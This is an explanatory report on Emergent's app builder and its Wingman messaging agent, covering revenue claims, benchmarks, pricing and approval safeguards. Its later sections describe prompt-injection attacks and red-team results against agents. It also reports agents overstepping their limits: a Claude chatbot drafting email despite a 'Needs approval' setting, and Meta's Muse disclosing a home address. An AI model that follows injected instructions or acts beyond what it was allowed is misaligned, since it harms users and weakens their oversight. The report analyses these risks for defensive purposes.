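# Emergent's Wingman agent and its $100 million revenue claim

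## What is Emergent, and what had it announced by April 2026?

Emergent is a startup with offices in San Francisco and Bengaluru. Its software lets people who cannot code build web and mobile apps by describing them in ordinary language. On 15 April 2026 the company launched a second product, Wingman, which takes instructions in WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage and acts in the user's email, calendar and work tools. Coverage of the launch repeated two figures about the company, a $70 million funding round and $100 million in yearly revenue.

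Emergent had announced both its funding round and its $100 million revenue figure before it launched Wingman. It announced the round on 20 January 2026, with Khosla Ventures and SoftBank Vision Fund 2 as the main investors. On 17 February, in a release that also announced a mobile version of its app builder, it reported an "annual run rate" of $100 million, which means the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year. Emergent announced Wingman eight weeks later, in a release titled *Meet Wingman*. Its web page about the launch restated the January round as background, and LAFFAZ's *Mukund Jha, Emergent*, an interview with the chief executive about Wingman, opens with the $100 million figure.

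Emergent reported the $100 million before it launched Wingman. That revenue came from the app builder, so it is not evidence of demand for the agent.

SiliconANGLE's *Emergent launches Wingman* (2026) describes the agent as an extension of Emergent's builder that applies the same conversational approach to everyday tasks. Mukund Jha, the chief executive, called it a move from software that supports a business to software that helps run it. By November 2026, Emergent described itself as a platform for entrepreneurs to "build and run custom software".

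### The founders and their changes of plan

Mukund Jha runs Emergent with his twin brother Madhav, the chief technology officer. Mukund worked at Google and then co-founded Dunzo, an Indian delivery company. Madhav has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Penn State and, according to his Y Combinator profile, was a founding member of the research team that built SageMaker, Amazon's service for developing machine-learning models.

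The brothers first planned only to automate testing, the slow, repetitive job on which developers spend much of their time, checking that an app's screens and buttons still work after each change. They took that idea into the summer 2024 batch of Y Combinator, an American accelerator that funds and coaches young companies in groups. Madhav Jha told AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, that they asked to change course on the first day because they had decided they could automate all of software development. Anthropic's *Emergent builds autonomous coding agents with Claude* explains their reasoning that a system that understood an app well enough to test it might as well build one. Mukund Jha described a slower realisation on the Infinite Curiosity Pod, a technology podcast, so the first-day account may be simplified.

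The second product was a coding agent for large companies. It sold slowly, and customer feedback took months to arrive. In January 2025 the brothers changed direction again, putting the agent behind a simple web page for people who do not program. They launched it commercially at the start of June 2025. AWS and Anthropic, which both sell services to Emergent, published these histories as customer stories. The stories are good sources for what the founders remember but weaker ones for how well the product works.

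Madhav Jha told AWS that Emergent's agent came first on SWE-bench Verified, and that this convinced the team they had built the best coding agent then on the market. The test consists of 500 real problems that users and developers reported in open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI system receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it never sees.

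Jha gave AWS no score or date, but a first place for a small company was plausible at the time. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on the test's public leaderboard by September 2025. Companies with fewer than 50 employees had made 33 of them, and the best of those solved 74.4% of the problems, compared with 76.8% for the overall leader. The leaderboard was also much smaller while Emergent was building its agent, with 41 entries in mid-November 2024. Teams run the test themselves and submit their own results.

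The ranking is no longer current. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which had assembled the test's 500 problems, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the answers or problem texts from memory. The testing firm Vals AI has since retired the test because scores have bunched near the top. Its archived results, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, show a best score of 97% as of September 2026, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached using only a command line. A newer model in a plain setup can now do very well on this test without Emergent's engineering. The test also involves repairing known faults in established Python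 libraries, which is a different job from building a booking system for somebody who cannot read the code.

This history also explains why sources disagree about when and where the company began. The business was under way by summer 2024, when it joined Y Combinator, but the public could not buy anything until June 2025. Emergent's press releases accurately say "Launched in 2025". Its Wingman page says "founded in 2025", which fits the June 2025 product launch better than the start of the company.

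Outlook Business, an Indian business magazine, reported in July 2026 that Emergent had its headquarters in San Francisco and about 95% of its 200 employees in India. The January and April releases carry a San Francisco dateline, while the Wingman page describes a "Bengaluru-based startup". Emergent (2026) used both cities in its July funding announcement.

### From a description to a working app

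Emergent calls its builder a vibe coding platform. Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and letting an AI model write the code. The user judges the result by trying it out and may never look at the code.

Emergent relies on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps by using tools such as email, a calendar or a code editor. If a user asks for a booking page, an agent saves the code to a file, runs it, fixes any errors and runs it again, whereas a chatbot can reply with a block of code and leave the rest to the user. Emergent's agents work on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in a data centre, and have full control of them.

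According to Anthropic, projects stalled after 10 to 15 steps with the first models Emergent tried. Those models forgot instructions within a session, left out code and put in a comment that the rest was unchanged, and got command syntax wrong. With Anthropic's Claude models, projects could run past 100 steps, and a typical finished app had more than 5,000 lines of code. This comparison comes from Emergent's supplier, though the faults it lists were familiar in AI coding at the time.

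Suppose the owner of a small clinic wants patients to book appointments online. The steps in this example follow descriptions of Emergent's builder by Anthropic and several reviewers. The owner types a paragraph saying that patients should choose a doctor and a free half-hour slot and get an email confirmation, and that the receptionist should see the day's appointments. The owner picks "full stack app" over a mobile app or a single landing page, and can also choose which company's AI model builds the app.

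Before writing code, the builder asks questions, often multiple choice, to settle details the owner had not thought to mention. For the clinic, it might ask whether patients need accounts or whether to send reminders.

The agents then plan the app and divide up the work. One builds the front end, the part patients see in a browser, such as a calendar, a booking form and a confirmation page. Another builds the back end, the program on the server that receives and processes bookings. HostAdvice's *Emergent Review 2026* lists the usual tools as React, a common toolkit for web pages, and FastAPI, a Python framework for servers. The back end stores its records in a database, which for a clinic would hold doctors, patients, time slots and bookings. It also handles logins and roles, so the receptionist can open the full list of bookings but patients can open only their own.

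Some of the hardest requirements are ones the owner never wrote down. For example, two patients may try to book the same slot within a second of each other. If the page only hides taken slots, both bookings will go through, because both patients loaded the page while the slot was free. The back end has to check again before saving and refuse the second request. The clinic owner probably wouldn't expect this problem, as a professional developer would, and has to rely on the agents to catch it.

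A third agent tests the app by running automated checks on the front and back ends and inspecting images of the pages for display problems. When something crashes, it reads the error report, traces the cause and tries to fix it. These checks are good at catching an app that does not run but less likely to catch one built on a wrong assumption, such as a calendar that offers appointments when the clinic is closed, because the same description guided both the code and the tests.

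The last of the agents puts the app online. On a paid plan, the owner can publish it at an Emergent web address or move it to another host, and can copy the code to GitHub, the site where most programmers store and share code. The owner requests later changes in the same chat, for example when the clinic hires a second receptionist or starts charging for missed appointments. The agents then edit the code and, if the app needs one, connect a payment service such as Stripe. Someone who can program can edit the code directly in the browser. If a change breaks something, the owner can return to an earlier version.

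### What reviewers found

The most detailed independent test is TechRadar's *Emergent no-code review*, which Christian Cawley published in July 2026. Cawley asked several app builders to make the same calculator, which shows how much Bitcoin or another asset a given budget would buy in dollars, euros and pounds. Emergent's app worked, looked attractive and displayed well on a phone. Emergent took 17 minutes to build it, about three times as long as the next slowest tool, Replit. Emergent charges for work in prepaid credits, and the job used nearly all of those available.

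Cawley liked that Emergent asked questions before adding currencies, which other builders had added without asking, though it also asked about things the request had already specified. Cawley found that free users could not publish an app and could share it only through a link that expired after 30 minutes. Overall, Cawley judged that Emergent had slipped behind its competitors.

That is one run of one small task, and the calculator stores no records, has no logins and takes no payments, so it tests little of what the clinic would need. The test may also be older than its publication date suggests, since Cawley credits Emergent with six million users, the company's figure in February.

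Other reviewers had more trouble with revisions than with the first draft. Hack'celeration gave Emergent 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use and reported that a small app, such as a booking list, appears quickly but that its details are hard to get right. Geekflare's *Is Emergent.sh Worth It?* describes building a property-listing site, a more demanding job than Cawley's, and reports that simple apps need few credits while repeated changes and bug fixes can use up a month's allowance. This is awkward for the clinic owner, because problems with closed Wednesdays and double bookings come to light after the first version is built, when each correction uses credits.

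Readers looking for more reviews may want to check who paid for them. *Hands-on with Emergent's vibe coding platform* (2025), on whatplugin.ai, carries a disclosure that its author made it in collaboration with Emergent.

Mukund Jha concedes some of these points. In The Next Web's *Emergent hits a $1.5bn valuation as vibe coding mints another unicorn* (2026), he calls design a weakness, since many AI-built sites look alike, and admits that success rates are lower than he wants, but he gives no figure there. A success rate would be the most useful fact about the builder, because it would show how often people who describe an app get one that meets their need.

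### Users, apps and apps in use

Emergent has published its totals often, and they have grown quickly. Articles tend to quote whichever figure was available, so each figure needs its date.

| Date | Users | Apps built | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | over 2 million | | Anthropic |
| 20 January 2026 | over 5 million | | Emergent |
| 17 February 2026 | over 6 million | over 7 million | Emergent |
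| 15 April 2026 | over 8 million | | Emergent |
| July 2026 | | over 12 million | Emergent |

These are all cumulative counts from the company or its suppliers, so the eight million users include people who tried the builder once and never came back. According to Emergent's Wingman page, more than 1.5 million people were using the platform each month in April 2026, or fewer than one in five of those who had ever used it.

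Most users are beginners, the group the company set out to reach, though the exact share is uncertain. The Next Web reports Jha's figure that 70% had never coded. An undated AWS profile puts the share at 80% and the total at 8.5 million users.

Jha told Outlook Business in July that many of the 12 million apps were hobby projects and that more than 100,000 were live and in daily use. That is roughly one app in 120, which makes it very hard to take two statements in Emergent's releases literally. The January release describes over five million users "building and shipping real products", and the April one credits more than eight million founders and business owners with creating and shipping "production-ready software".

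The ratio can be low even if the builder works well, because an app that takes 15 minutes to make is easy to throw away, and people will make several before they keep one. Free users also cannot publish their apps. The 100,000 figure may also exclude apps whose owners moved the code to another host, but Jha did not explain how Emergent counts them.

Some of the apps in daily use serve real businesses. Jha's examples include a roofer in Ohio who replaced five tools with one system and a car detailer in Florida who rebuilt a website in four days. He also told Outlook Business that 30% of the apps in daily use had payment features, which would be about 30,000 apps.

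## What does Wingman do, and how does an agent work inside a messaging app?

Wingman does office chores for people who send it instructions in WhatsApp, Telegram or iMessage. In a Fortune column, *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI clone of himself*, Jha (2026) argued that the work after a launch wears business owners down, such as unanswered customer emails and prospects they meant to follow up with.

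Wingman reaches the user's accounts through connectors, which are links that let an agent read from and act in another service. The user usually creates a connector by signing in. At launch, Emergent listed connectors for Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar, Slack, GitHub and customer databases, where sales teams record their contacts and deals. Its product page later also listed LinkedIn, X and Notion.

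The number of connectors is unclear. Emergent's product page lists "30+" in the price table and "300+" in the answers to common questions. *Threat Modeling a Connected Agent* (Pidathala, 2026) describes a security test that used more than 18 of them. Pidathala works for Straiker, a security firm that Emergent hired to attack Wingman before its launch. At launch, Emergent promised that users would need no API keys, the long passwords that one program uses to get into another. The product page now mentions both sign-in and API keys, so some connectors probably need more setup than others.

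A user can run several agents at once and give each its own job. Emergent's examples are separate agents for the calendar, social media and sales outreach. The sales agent might look up a company before a call, draft an email to it and record the contact in the customer database. Users can also adjust the agents' tone and personality.

According to *Buzzy vibe-coding startup Emergent is launching an AI agent*, an automated summary of a news article, Wingman has "its own phone number and email". Emergent does not confirm this in its launch post or on its product page. The summary refers to Wingman as a whole, so it does not support the claim that each of a user's agents has a separate number and address.

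The part of the claim about a phone number is probably true but unremarkable, because every WhatsApp account belongs to a phone number and Wingman needs at least one for users to write to. A separate email address would matter more, because clients would then get replies from Wingman's address instead of the owner's. But Emergent describes the agent as working in the owner's Gmail or Outlook account.

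### What happens during a run

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. By itself, it cannot open an inbox or start work at seven in the morning. An agent combines a language model with ordinary software that does these things. Emergent has described what Wingman does at most stages of a job but much less about how it works, though the mechanics are fairly standard across agents of this kind.

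According to SiliconANGLE, Wingman starts work when the user writes to it, at a scheduled time, or when a new message or email arrives. In a typical agent, the messaging company sends the user's text and an identifier for the sender to the agent company's server. For scheduled work, the server keeps a list of jobs and times and checks it regularly. For email, the server either receives a notice of new mail from a service such as Gmail or checks for it every few minutes.

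Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* explains how Hermes, a comparable agent, works inside messaging apps. A single background program connects to every messaging app the user has set up, tracks conversations and starts scheduled jobs. Wingman presumably has something similar, since it works in three messaging apps.

The server then puts together the text for the model. Models keep nothing from one call to the next, so the server has to send everything relevant each time. That normally includes:

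- standing instructions, such as who the user is and what tone to take
- saved preferences
- recent messages from the conversation
- the new message or email
- a list of available tools, with a short description of each

A model can take in only so much text at once, and longer inputs cost more, so the server has to leave some things out. If it leaves out something the model needs, the agent will seem forgetful.

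A tool is an action the software can carry out for the model, such as searching a calendar or saving a draft email. To use one, the model writes a short request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and the details, such as a calendar search for Friday between noon and 6 pm. The software reads the request and contacts Google or Microsoft, using the permission the user gave at sign-in.

Because the model can only request actions, the software can refuse them. Pidathala recommends that every connected agent work this way, with a separate layer of software deciding whether each action may go ahead. The software can also pause and ask the user. An agent can use this step to enforce what Emergent calls trust boundaries, which separate what Wingman does alone from what it asks the user to confirm.

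After carrying out a request, the software adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model may request another tool, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply, which the software sends to the chat. A simple question might take two calls, and a research task might take dozens. The software also adds any errors to the text. If the user's sign-in has expired, the model should tell the user to sign in again, though a weaker model may repeat the failed request.

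Wingman can also use web pages and run code, and Straiker tested both. Emergent runs each job in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that limits the damage when something goes wrong. According to Pidathala, Wingman and the app builder share sandboxes and the software that coordinates agents, so Emergent did not have to build Wingman from scratch. An agent goes through much the same cycle of requests and results whether it is repairing a booking page or moving a meeting.

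When a run ends, the software has to keep some information from it. Martechvibe's *Emergent Introduces Wingman, an Autonomous Agent for Task Management*, which closely follows the press release, distinguishes short-term context from saved preferences and routines. Short-term context is the recent conversation, which lets a user write "make it four o'clock instead" without explaining what "it" is. A preference might be "no meetings before ten", and a routine might be a sales summary every Monday.

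Agents usually store preferences as short notes in a database and add the relevant ones to the model's prompt in later runs. The model itself does not change. Emergent promises that Wingman "gets sharper over time", and a growing collection of notes could have that effect. But if a user turns down one Friday meeting and the agent saves "never on Fridays", it will repeat the mistake in every later run until somebody notices. Emergent advertises "prolonged memory" on its product page but does not explain there how users can read or correct what Wingman has saved.

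It is also unclear which language model Wingman uses. AI News (2026) reported that users can choose among several, including the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic, or use Emergent's own to save money. But the same passage describes choosing between full-stack and mobile apps, which are options in Emergent's app builder, so the article may have confused Wingman with the builder. Claude is a reasonable guess, because Anthropic reports that Emergent spent two weeks restructuring its whole agent system around Claude, and Wingman shares the builder's coordinating software. However, that work predates Wingman, and Emergent may have changed models since.

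It is also unclear who hosts Wingman. It runs in the cloud, so users do not need to keep a computer on. Emergent is an AWS customer, but that does not show whose data centres handle Wingman's work. Emergent promises never to train on customers' data. A user with confidential client emails would also want to know which other companies receive the text, because a model has to read an email before it can draft a reply.

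### Moving a client's meeting

Suppose a freelance designer in Bengaluru has a half-hour call scheduled with a client in London for 3 pm London time on a Thursday in July. On Tuesday the client emails to ask if they can move it to Friday afternoon. The designer has connected Gmail and Google Calendar to Wingman and talks to it in WhatsApp. Emergent has described the features needed to reschedule the call, and the details below are based on how such agents usually work.

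The run starts when the email arrives. The server sends the model the email, the list of tools and the designer's saved preferences. The two relevant preferences are to have half an hour between calls and to finish work by 8 pm.

The model first has to identify which meeting the client means. It requests a calendar search for Thursday, which returns one call with this client, at 7:30 pm Bengaluru time. Bengaluru is four and a half hours ahead of London in summer. The model then requests Friday's events, and the designer already has a call from 5:30 to 6:30 pm. Adding the half-hour gap after that call gives 7 pm, or 2:30 pm in London, which fits the client's request and the designer's working day.

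Next, the model requests a tool to save a draft reply in Gmail that offers the client Friday at 2:30 pm London time. Once the software confirms it has saved the draft, the model writes a WhatsApp message to the designer. A good message would explain what the client wants, give the new time in both cities, show the draft and ask whether to send it. The run has taken four calls to the model, two for the calendar searches, one for the draft and one for the message.

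Scout's *Email and Calendar*, a guide from another company that offers agents, similarly advises users to have their agents draft before sending, confirm the recipient, subject and time zone, and give a short reason for each scheduling decision. In this example, the most likely mistake is the time zone. The designer, reading in Bengaluru, might well approve a draft that offered "Friday at 7" because the time would be right there, even though it would be wrong in London.

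The designer's reply of "yes" starts a second run, and the model can't interpret it without the short-term context from the first. The server has to include the earlier message and a reference to the draft so that the model can request to send the right email. Wingman might not wait for the "yes", because Emergent's launch post describes required confirmation for messages to large groups, while Jha's column and the product page describe it for sending in general.

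If the client accepts by email on Wednesday, that email starts a third run. The agent has to connect the acceptance with Tuesday's offer, check that nobody else has booked the slot in the meantime, and move the calendar event. An agent can hold the slot with a provisional calendar entry when it makes the offer, but it then has to delete the entry if the client says no.

If the designer also had a sales agent watching the inbox, both agents might answer the client. Emergent says each agent is responsible for a different area of work, but its launch post does not cover emails that fall into two areas.

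### The case for chat, and its limits

Emergent's main argument for chat is that people already use it. Its launch post cites WhatsApp's more than two billion users and points out that businesses in India, Southeast Asia, Latin America and parts of Africa and Europe depend on the app. A shop owner can approve a reply on a phone between customers, without downloading anything or learning a new interface. The agent can also alert the owner with an ordinary notification, whereas a web dashboard helps only when someone remembers to open it. Jha wrote in Fortune that such an agent "does not need a glossy interface".

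The launch post contrasts Wingman with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026. Users can give instructions to both through messaging apps. The main difference for a beginner is that Emergent runs the Wingman software for its users. One customer quoted on the product page was glad not to have to buy a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, just to run an agent.

Chat suits the designer's meeting because the agent asks one question, which the designer can answer in a word. It works much less well when there is more to check. If a sales agent drafts forty emails, the user has to scroll through all forty or approve some without reading them. Six flights with different prices, stops and arrival times are easier to compare in a table than in a string of messages. To change the third step of a weekly routine, the user has to describe the change and hope the agent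 understands, because there is no diagram to edit.

A chat also shows messages in the order they arrive, so messages about different jobs get mixed together. If three agents each ask a question in the same conversation, a "yes" could answer any of them. Reply buttons or separate threads can reduce the confusion, but messaging apps differ in what they offer. Nous Research compares more than a dozen apps on features such as images, files and threads. An agent that works in several apps has to keep to the features they share or behave differently in each.

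Filip Kozera, the chief executive of the startup Wordware, prefers to combine messaging with a separate app. According to Sacra's *Standalone Agent as Mission Control*, his agent, Sauna, accepts tasks through iMessage and Slack and works on them in the background. Users then inspect the results and approve actions in the separate app, which arranges jobs in columns, including one for work in progress and one for work awaiting review. Kozera is selling a competing design, but the reasoning is sound, because users can give an instruction in one sentence but may need a whole screen to check a long piece of work.

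Wingman users may need other screens more than the launch post suggests. They normally have to leave a chat to sign in to a service such as Gmail. Emergent's product page also advertises one-tap controls for cutting off a connection or stopping the agent, which may mean Wingman has a separate settings screen.

### Price and trial

New users get a few free credits without entering a credit card. Their first month then costs $1 and includes 100 credits. According to the product page in May 2026, a light task such as a daily brief uses one or two credits, and deeper work such as research uses three to five. A daily brief for 30 days would therefore use 30 to 60 credits, leaving enough for 8 to 23 research tasks.

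That is enough for a fair trial. Emergent also lists "unlimited tasks" under Wingman's Standard Plan, which is hard to reconcile with a charge for each task. It may mean users can run as many tasks as their credits cover. Emergent's examples don't include runs that start when an email arrives. If those use credits too, a user's costs will depend partly on how much email they receive.

Wingman's regular price after the $1 first month is uncertain. AI News reported plans at $20 and $200 a month, but its article seems to confuse Wingman with Emergent's app builder. Emergent's *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)*, which covers the builder, lists a Standard plan at $20 a month for 100 credits. Wingman's plan is also called Standard and includes 100 credits in the trial month, so $20 is plausible for Wingman too.

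### Weaknesses, tests and changes since April

Jha wrote in Fortune that customers ask whether the agent might delete all their email, buy them the wrong ticket or write something odd to a client, and he called these worries "not hypothetical". He argued that an agent should take on more only after a long run of getting the basics right, and only if the user chooses to allow it. He came close to admitting that new users should not trust Wingman with much. He gave no figures for how often it makes mistakes.

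There is little independent evidence of how well Wingman works. TechRadar's July review covers the app builder. Straiker tested Wingman, but it did so at Emergent's request and looked at prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in an email or web page for an instruction from its user. That test shows little about how well Wingman manages a calendar. AI News considered tools like OpenClaw and Wingman suitable for hobbyists at this stage, but its objections are about AI-written code, so they apply mainly to the app builder.

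Emergent's product page carries praise from customers, including one who replaced a human assistant with Wingman, but Emergent chose which comments to publish. There seems to be no independent hands-on test of Wingman's everyday work. A reviewer could run a simple, useful test by sending fifty rescheduling requests to an inbox, some with vague dates or different time zones, and counting how many led to the right meeting at the right time and how often the user had to step in.

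The clearest change since April is in how Emergent markets Wingman. SiliconANGLE introduced it as a personal agent for everyone, while *Emergent launches Wingman autonomous AI agent for work* (Mitchell, 2026) described it as a tool for professionals and businesses. By May, Emergent was marketing it on the product page as an "AI assistant for running a small business".

The narrower pitch fits the company's later plans. *Meet the man behind the Saas-Pocalypse* (Jackson, 2026) reported in July that Emergent would use new funding to expand from coding tools into an "operating system" for small and medium businesses. An agent that answers email and updates customer records would be an obvious part of that. But Emergent did not mention the assistant when it described itself in November as a platform for custom software.

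## Which actions does Wingman take without asking, and how much do approvals protect the user?

In its launch post, Emergent sets Wingman's trust boundaries between routine and consequential actions. Its two examples of routine work are pulling a research summary and scheduling a recurring meeting. Wingman pauses before it messages a large group, modifies important data or deletes records.

Emergent's post does not define "large" or "important", so Wingman might message a group of eight or overwrite a customer's address without asking. *Emergent launches Wingman AI agent for workplace tasks* (Salivio, 2026) kept both words, but AI News left them out, so its readers would expect Wingman to wait before changing any data or messaging any group.

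It is also unclear whether Wingman asks before replying to a single client, which is probably one of the most common jobs a small business would give it. Emergent's own descriptions differ on this. The automated news summary *Buzzy vibe-coding startup Emergent is launching an AI agent* mentions human review of outgoing communications. The most specific account, Straiker's *Red-Teaming Wingman Before a Single User Touched It*, reports that the security test before the launch led to tightened confirmation on external sends, public posts, permission grants and destructive actions. So Wingman probably asks before it emails a client, though "tightened" could mean that it asks more often than before but not every time.

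Emergent does not explain in the post who or what decides whether an action is routine or consequential. It may keep a fixed list, or a language model may judge each action. Emergent also doesn't say there whether users can change which actions need approval, for example by requiring it for every email or waiving it for one colleague. It mentions no log of what the agent has done and no way to undo it. A log would matter most after Wingman had worked alone overnight. Pidathala recommends that companies record what an agent read, what it proposed, what the user confirmed and what happened in the end.

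Users of some other agents can see more of the rule for when the agent asks permission. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance.

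### Six actions compared

The table applies the launch post's rule to six things a small business might ask of Wingman.

| Action | Can the user reverse it? | People it affects | Does Wingman ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise research on a competitor | Nothing to reverse | The user | No |
| Schedule a weekly meeting | Yes, but invitations may already be out | The user and the guests | No |
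| Email a price to one client | No | One client | Unclear |
| Email an offer to 500 customers | No | 500 customers | Yes |
| Change a client's phone number in the customer database | Yes, if the old number still exists somewhere | One client and the staff | Unclear |
| Delete a client's record | Only from a backup or a recycle bin | One client and the staff | Yes |

The rule is clear for the research summary, the mass email and the deletion. The weekly meeting is a less obvious case, but the rule is clear there too. If the agent invites twelve people at the wrong hour, the user can correct the calendar, but the invitations will already have gone out.

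The email to one client is the most serious gap. Once the client has read a price that is too low, the owner has to honour it or have an awkward conversation. That mistake could easily cost more than a clumsy newsletter to 500 people, so the number of recipients is a poor guide to the harm. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 Guardian report with a headline about Muse, Meta's personal agent, giving out a user's home address without permission and sending a buyer to the house. A message to a single buyer would not count as a message to a large group.

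The launch announcement's list of actions that need confirmation doesn't include public posts, though in one of Emergent's examples Wingman drafts a content creator's social media posts and schedules them across platforms. Strangers can copy a post before its author deletes it, so posting belongs in nearly the same category as sending a mass email. Straiker includes public posts among the actions with tighter confirmation, but a user might still approve a month's schedule at once without reading every post.

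### When software treats a risky action as routine

An approval step helps only if the software flags the actions that need approval. A fixed list of those actions is predictable but crude, because the same email tool can send a note to the user or an offer to 500 customers. A language model can take the recipient and the wording into account, but it will sometimes misclassify an action.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often this kind of sorting fails. A Claude model read the names and descriptions of 120 agent tools and labelled each tool by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting. Three people had labelled the same tools by hand. Yan then simulated a user who bans one kind of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools the ban should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.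 Passing doubtful cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%.

Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the error rate for ordinary email and calendar tools may well be lower. The model was also inconsistent, giving five of ten difficult tools different action labels when it labelled each one ten times. With that inconsistency, Wingman would sometimes ask a user before taking an action and other times take the same action without asking.

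Michael and Roesner saw something similar in a finished product. With "Needs approval" selected, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, then said it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does no harm by itself, but the user had chosen a setting that appeared to rule this out and could prevent it only by withdrawing access to the tool.

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do something its user didn't want. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that did more than expected within the workspace the practitioners had opened to them. If a user lets Wingman tidy a customer database, it may merge the records of two clients with the same surname.

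### When reading is enough to cause harm

Wingman has to read email and calendars all day, and it would be useless if it asked for approval each time. But reading puts private information into the text that the language model works from, and that information can end up in a reply or summary for the wrong person. Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection.

Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's instructions and the contents of an email as one stream of text. The agent is already signed in, so an attacker doesn't need the user's password and only has to get the agent to read a message. Pidathala found that the most effective attacks on Wingman resembled ordinary business tasks, so telling a model to ignore anything suspicious is a weak defence.

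Asking the user to confirm before sending would stop some of these attacks, but data can also leak through a web page or a shared document. Pidathala therefore recommends that separate software check where data came from and where it is going. Recurring jobs need the same care, because an instruction that gets into one may run again while the user is asleep.

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection, but some resist it much better than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since replaced both.

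Even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a substantial risk, because an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one message will tend to resist similar ones, but an attacker can also vary the messages.

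Later models did better in a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each on the software available in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, and the average success rate without a reviewer was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer switched on and 19.03% succeeded with full access.

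Anthropic paid for that comparison, and both companies have released newer models since. The comparison tested the models through a browser connection without the protections that each company builds into its own browser extension. The model Wingman uses is unknown, and the gap between 0.09% and 19.03% is wide enough that switching model suppliers could affect a user's safety more than anything in the approval rule.

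Straiker's test is more relevant because it targeted Wingman itself. The testers set up two mock organisations with realistic data and simulated attackers, then gave the agent everyday requests such as checking an inbox or preparing for a meeting. Pidathala counts eight exploits that used six techniques, and a single harmless-sounding request from the user set off each exploit.

It is hard to tell how well Wingman did. In a shorter version of the case study, Straiker writes that the agent's defences "held up against each class" of attack, but the same document mentions confirmed findings that became regression tests, which engineers repeat after every change. Most likely, some attacks worked and Emergent fixed the weaknesses before launch. Straiker doesn't say how often attacks succeeded before or after the fixes, and it published the results as a customer story.

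### When the user approves without checking

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

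The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default. Still, the drop over a session is consistent with people getting tired, and business owners answering Wingman between customers would probably show it too.

The participants in Yan's main experiment were closer to Wingman's market. They were 113 people in the United States who did not work in software, and each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

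Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the unnecessary ones. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. It referred all seven unnecessary actions, and participants approved 46% of them. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. These participants approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about.

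The third group, who wrote their own rules, mostly chose "ask" (in 114 of 140 rules) and then approved the requests. They saw fewer requests than the people who decided on every action, so fatigue is not an obvious explanation. The comparison is weakened because they saw only the actions that their rules had sent back to them. But they also blocked the smallest share of unnecessary actions overall. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

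Emergent promises that Wingman will ask before certain actions, including deletion. In Yan's experiment, one unnecessary action was to permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 35% to 59% of the people who saw that request approved it, depending on the group. No real files could be lost, so people may be more careful with their own records.

Badly written approval requests make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a technical command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some cases involved both.

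"Send this email to 500 customers?" is much easier to understand than a line of code, which gives Wingman an advantage over coding agents. People seem to review requests more carefully when they understand them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Wingman would lose this advantage if it shortened requests to fit a phone screen and left out the recipients or the attachment.

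### Why imperfect limits still help

Approvals still offer some protection. The people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unnecessary ones and approved 94% of the necessary ones. Without an approval step, all seven unnecessary actions would have gone ahead. Even a distracted owner will probably notice a message to the wrong client some of the time.

Limits that don't depend on anyone's attention are more reliable. In the same experiment, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked every unnecessary reading of bank transactions and messages without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 people in that group chose that rule. Most users will not set strict limits themselves, so the limits Emergent sets by default matter more than the options it offers. The automated news summary mentions "restricted default permissions" in Wingman but doesn't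 list them.

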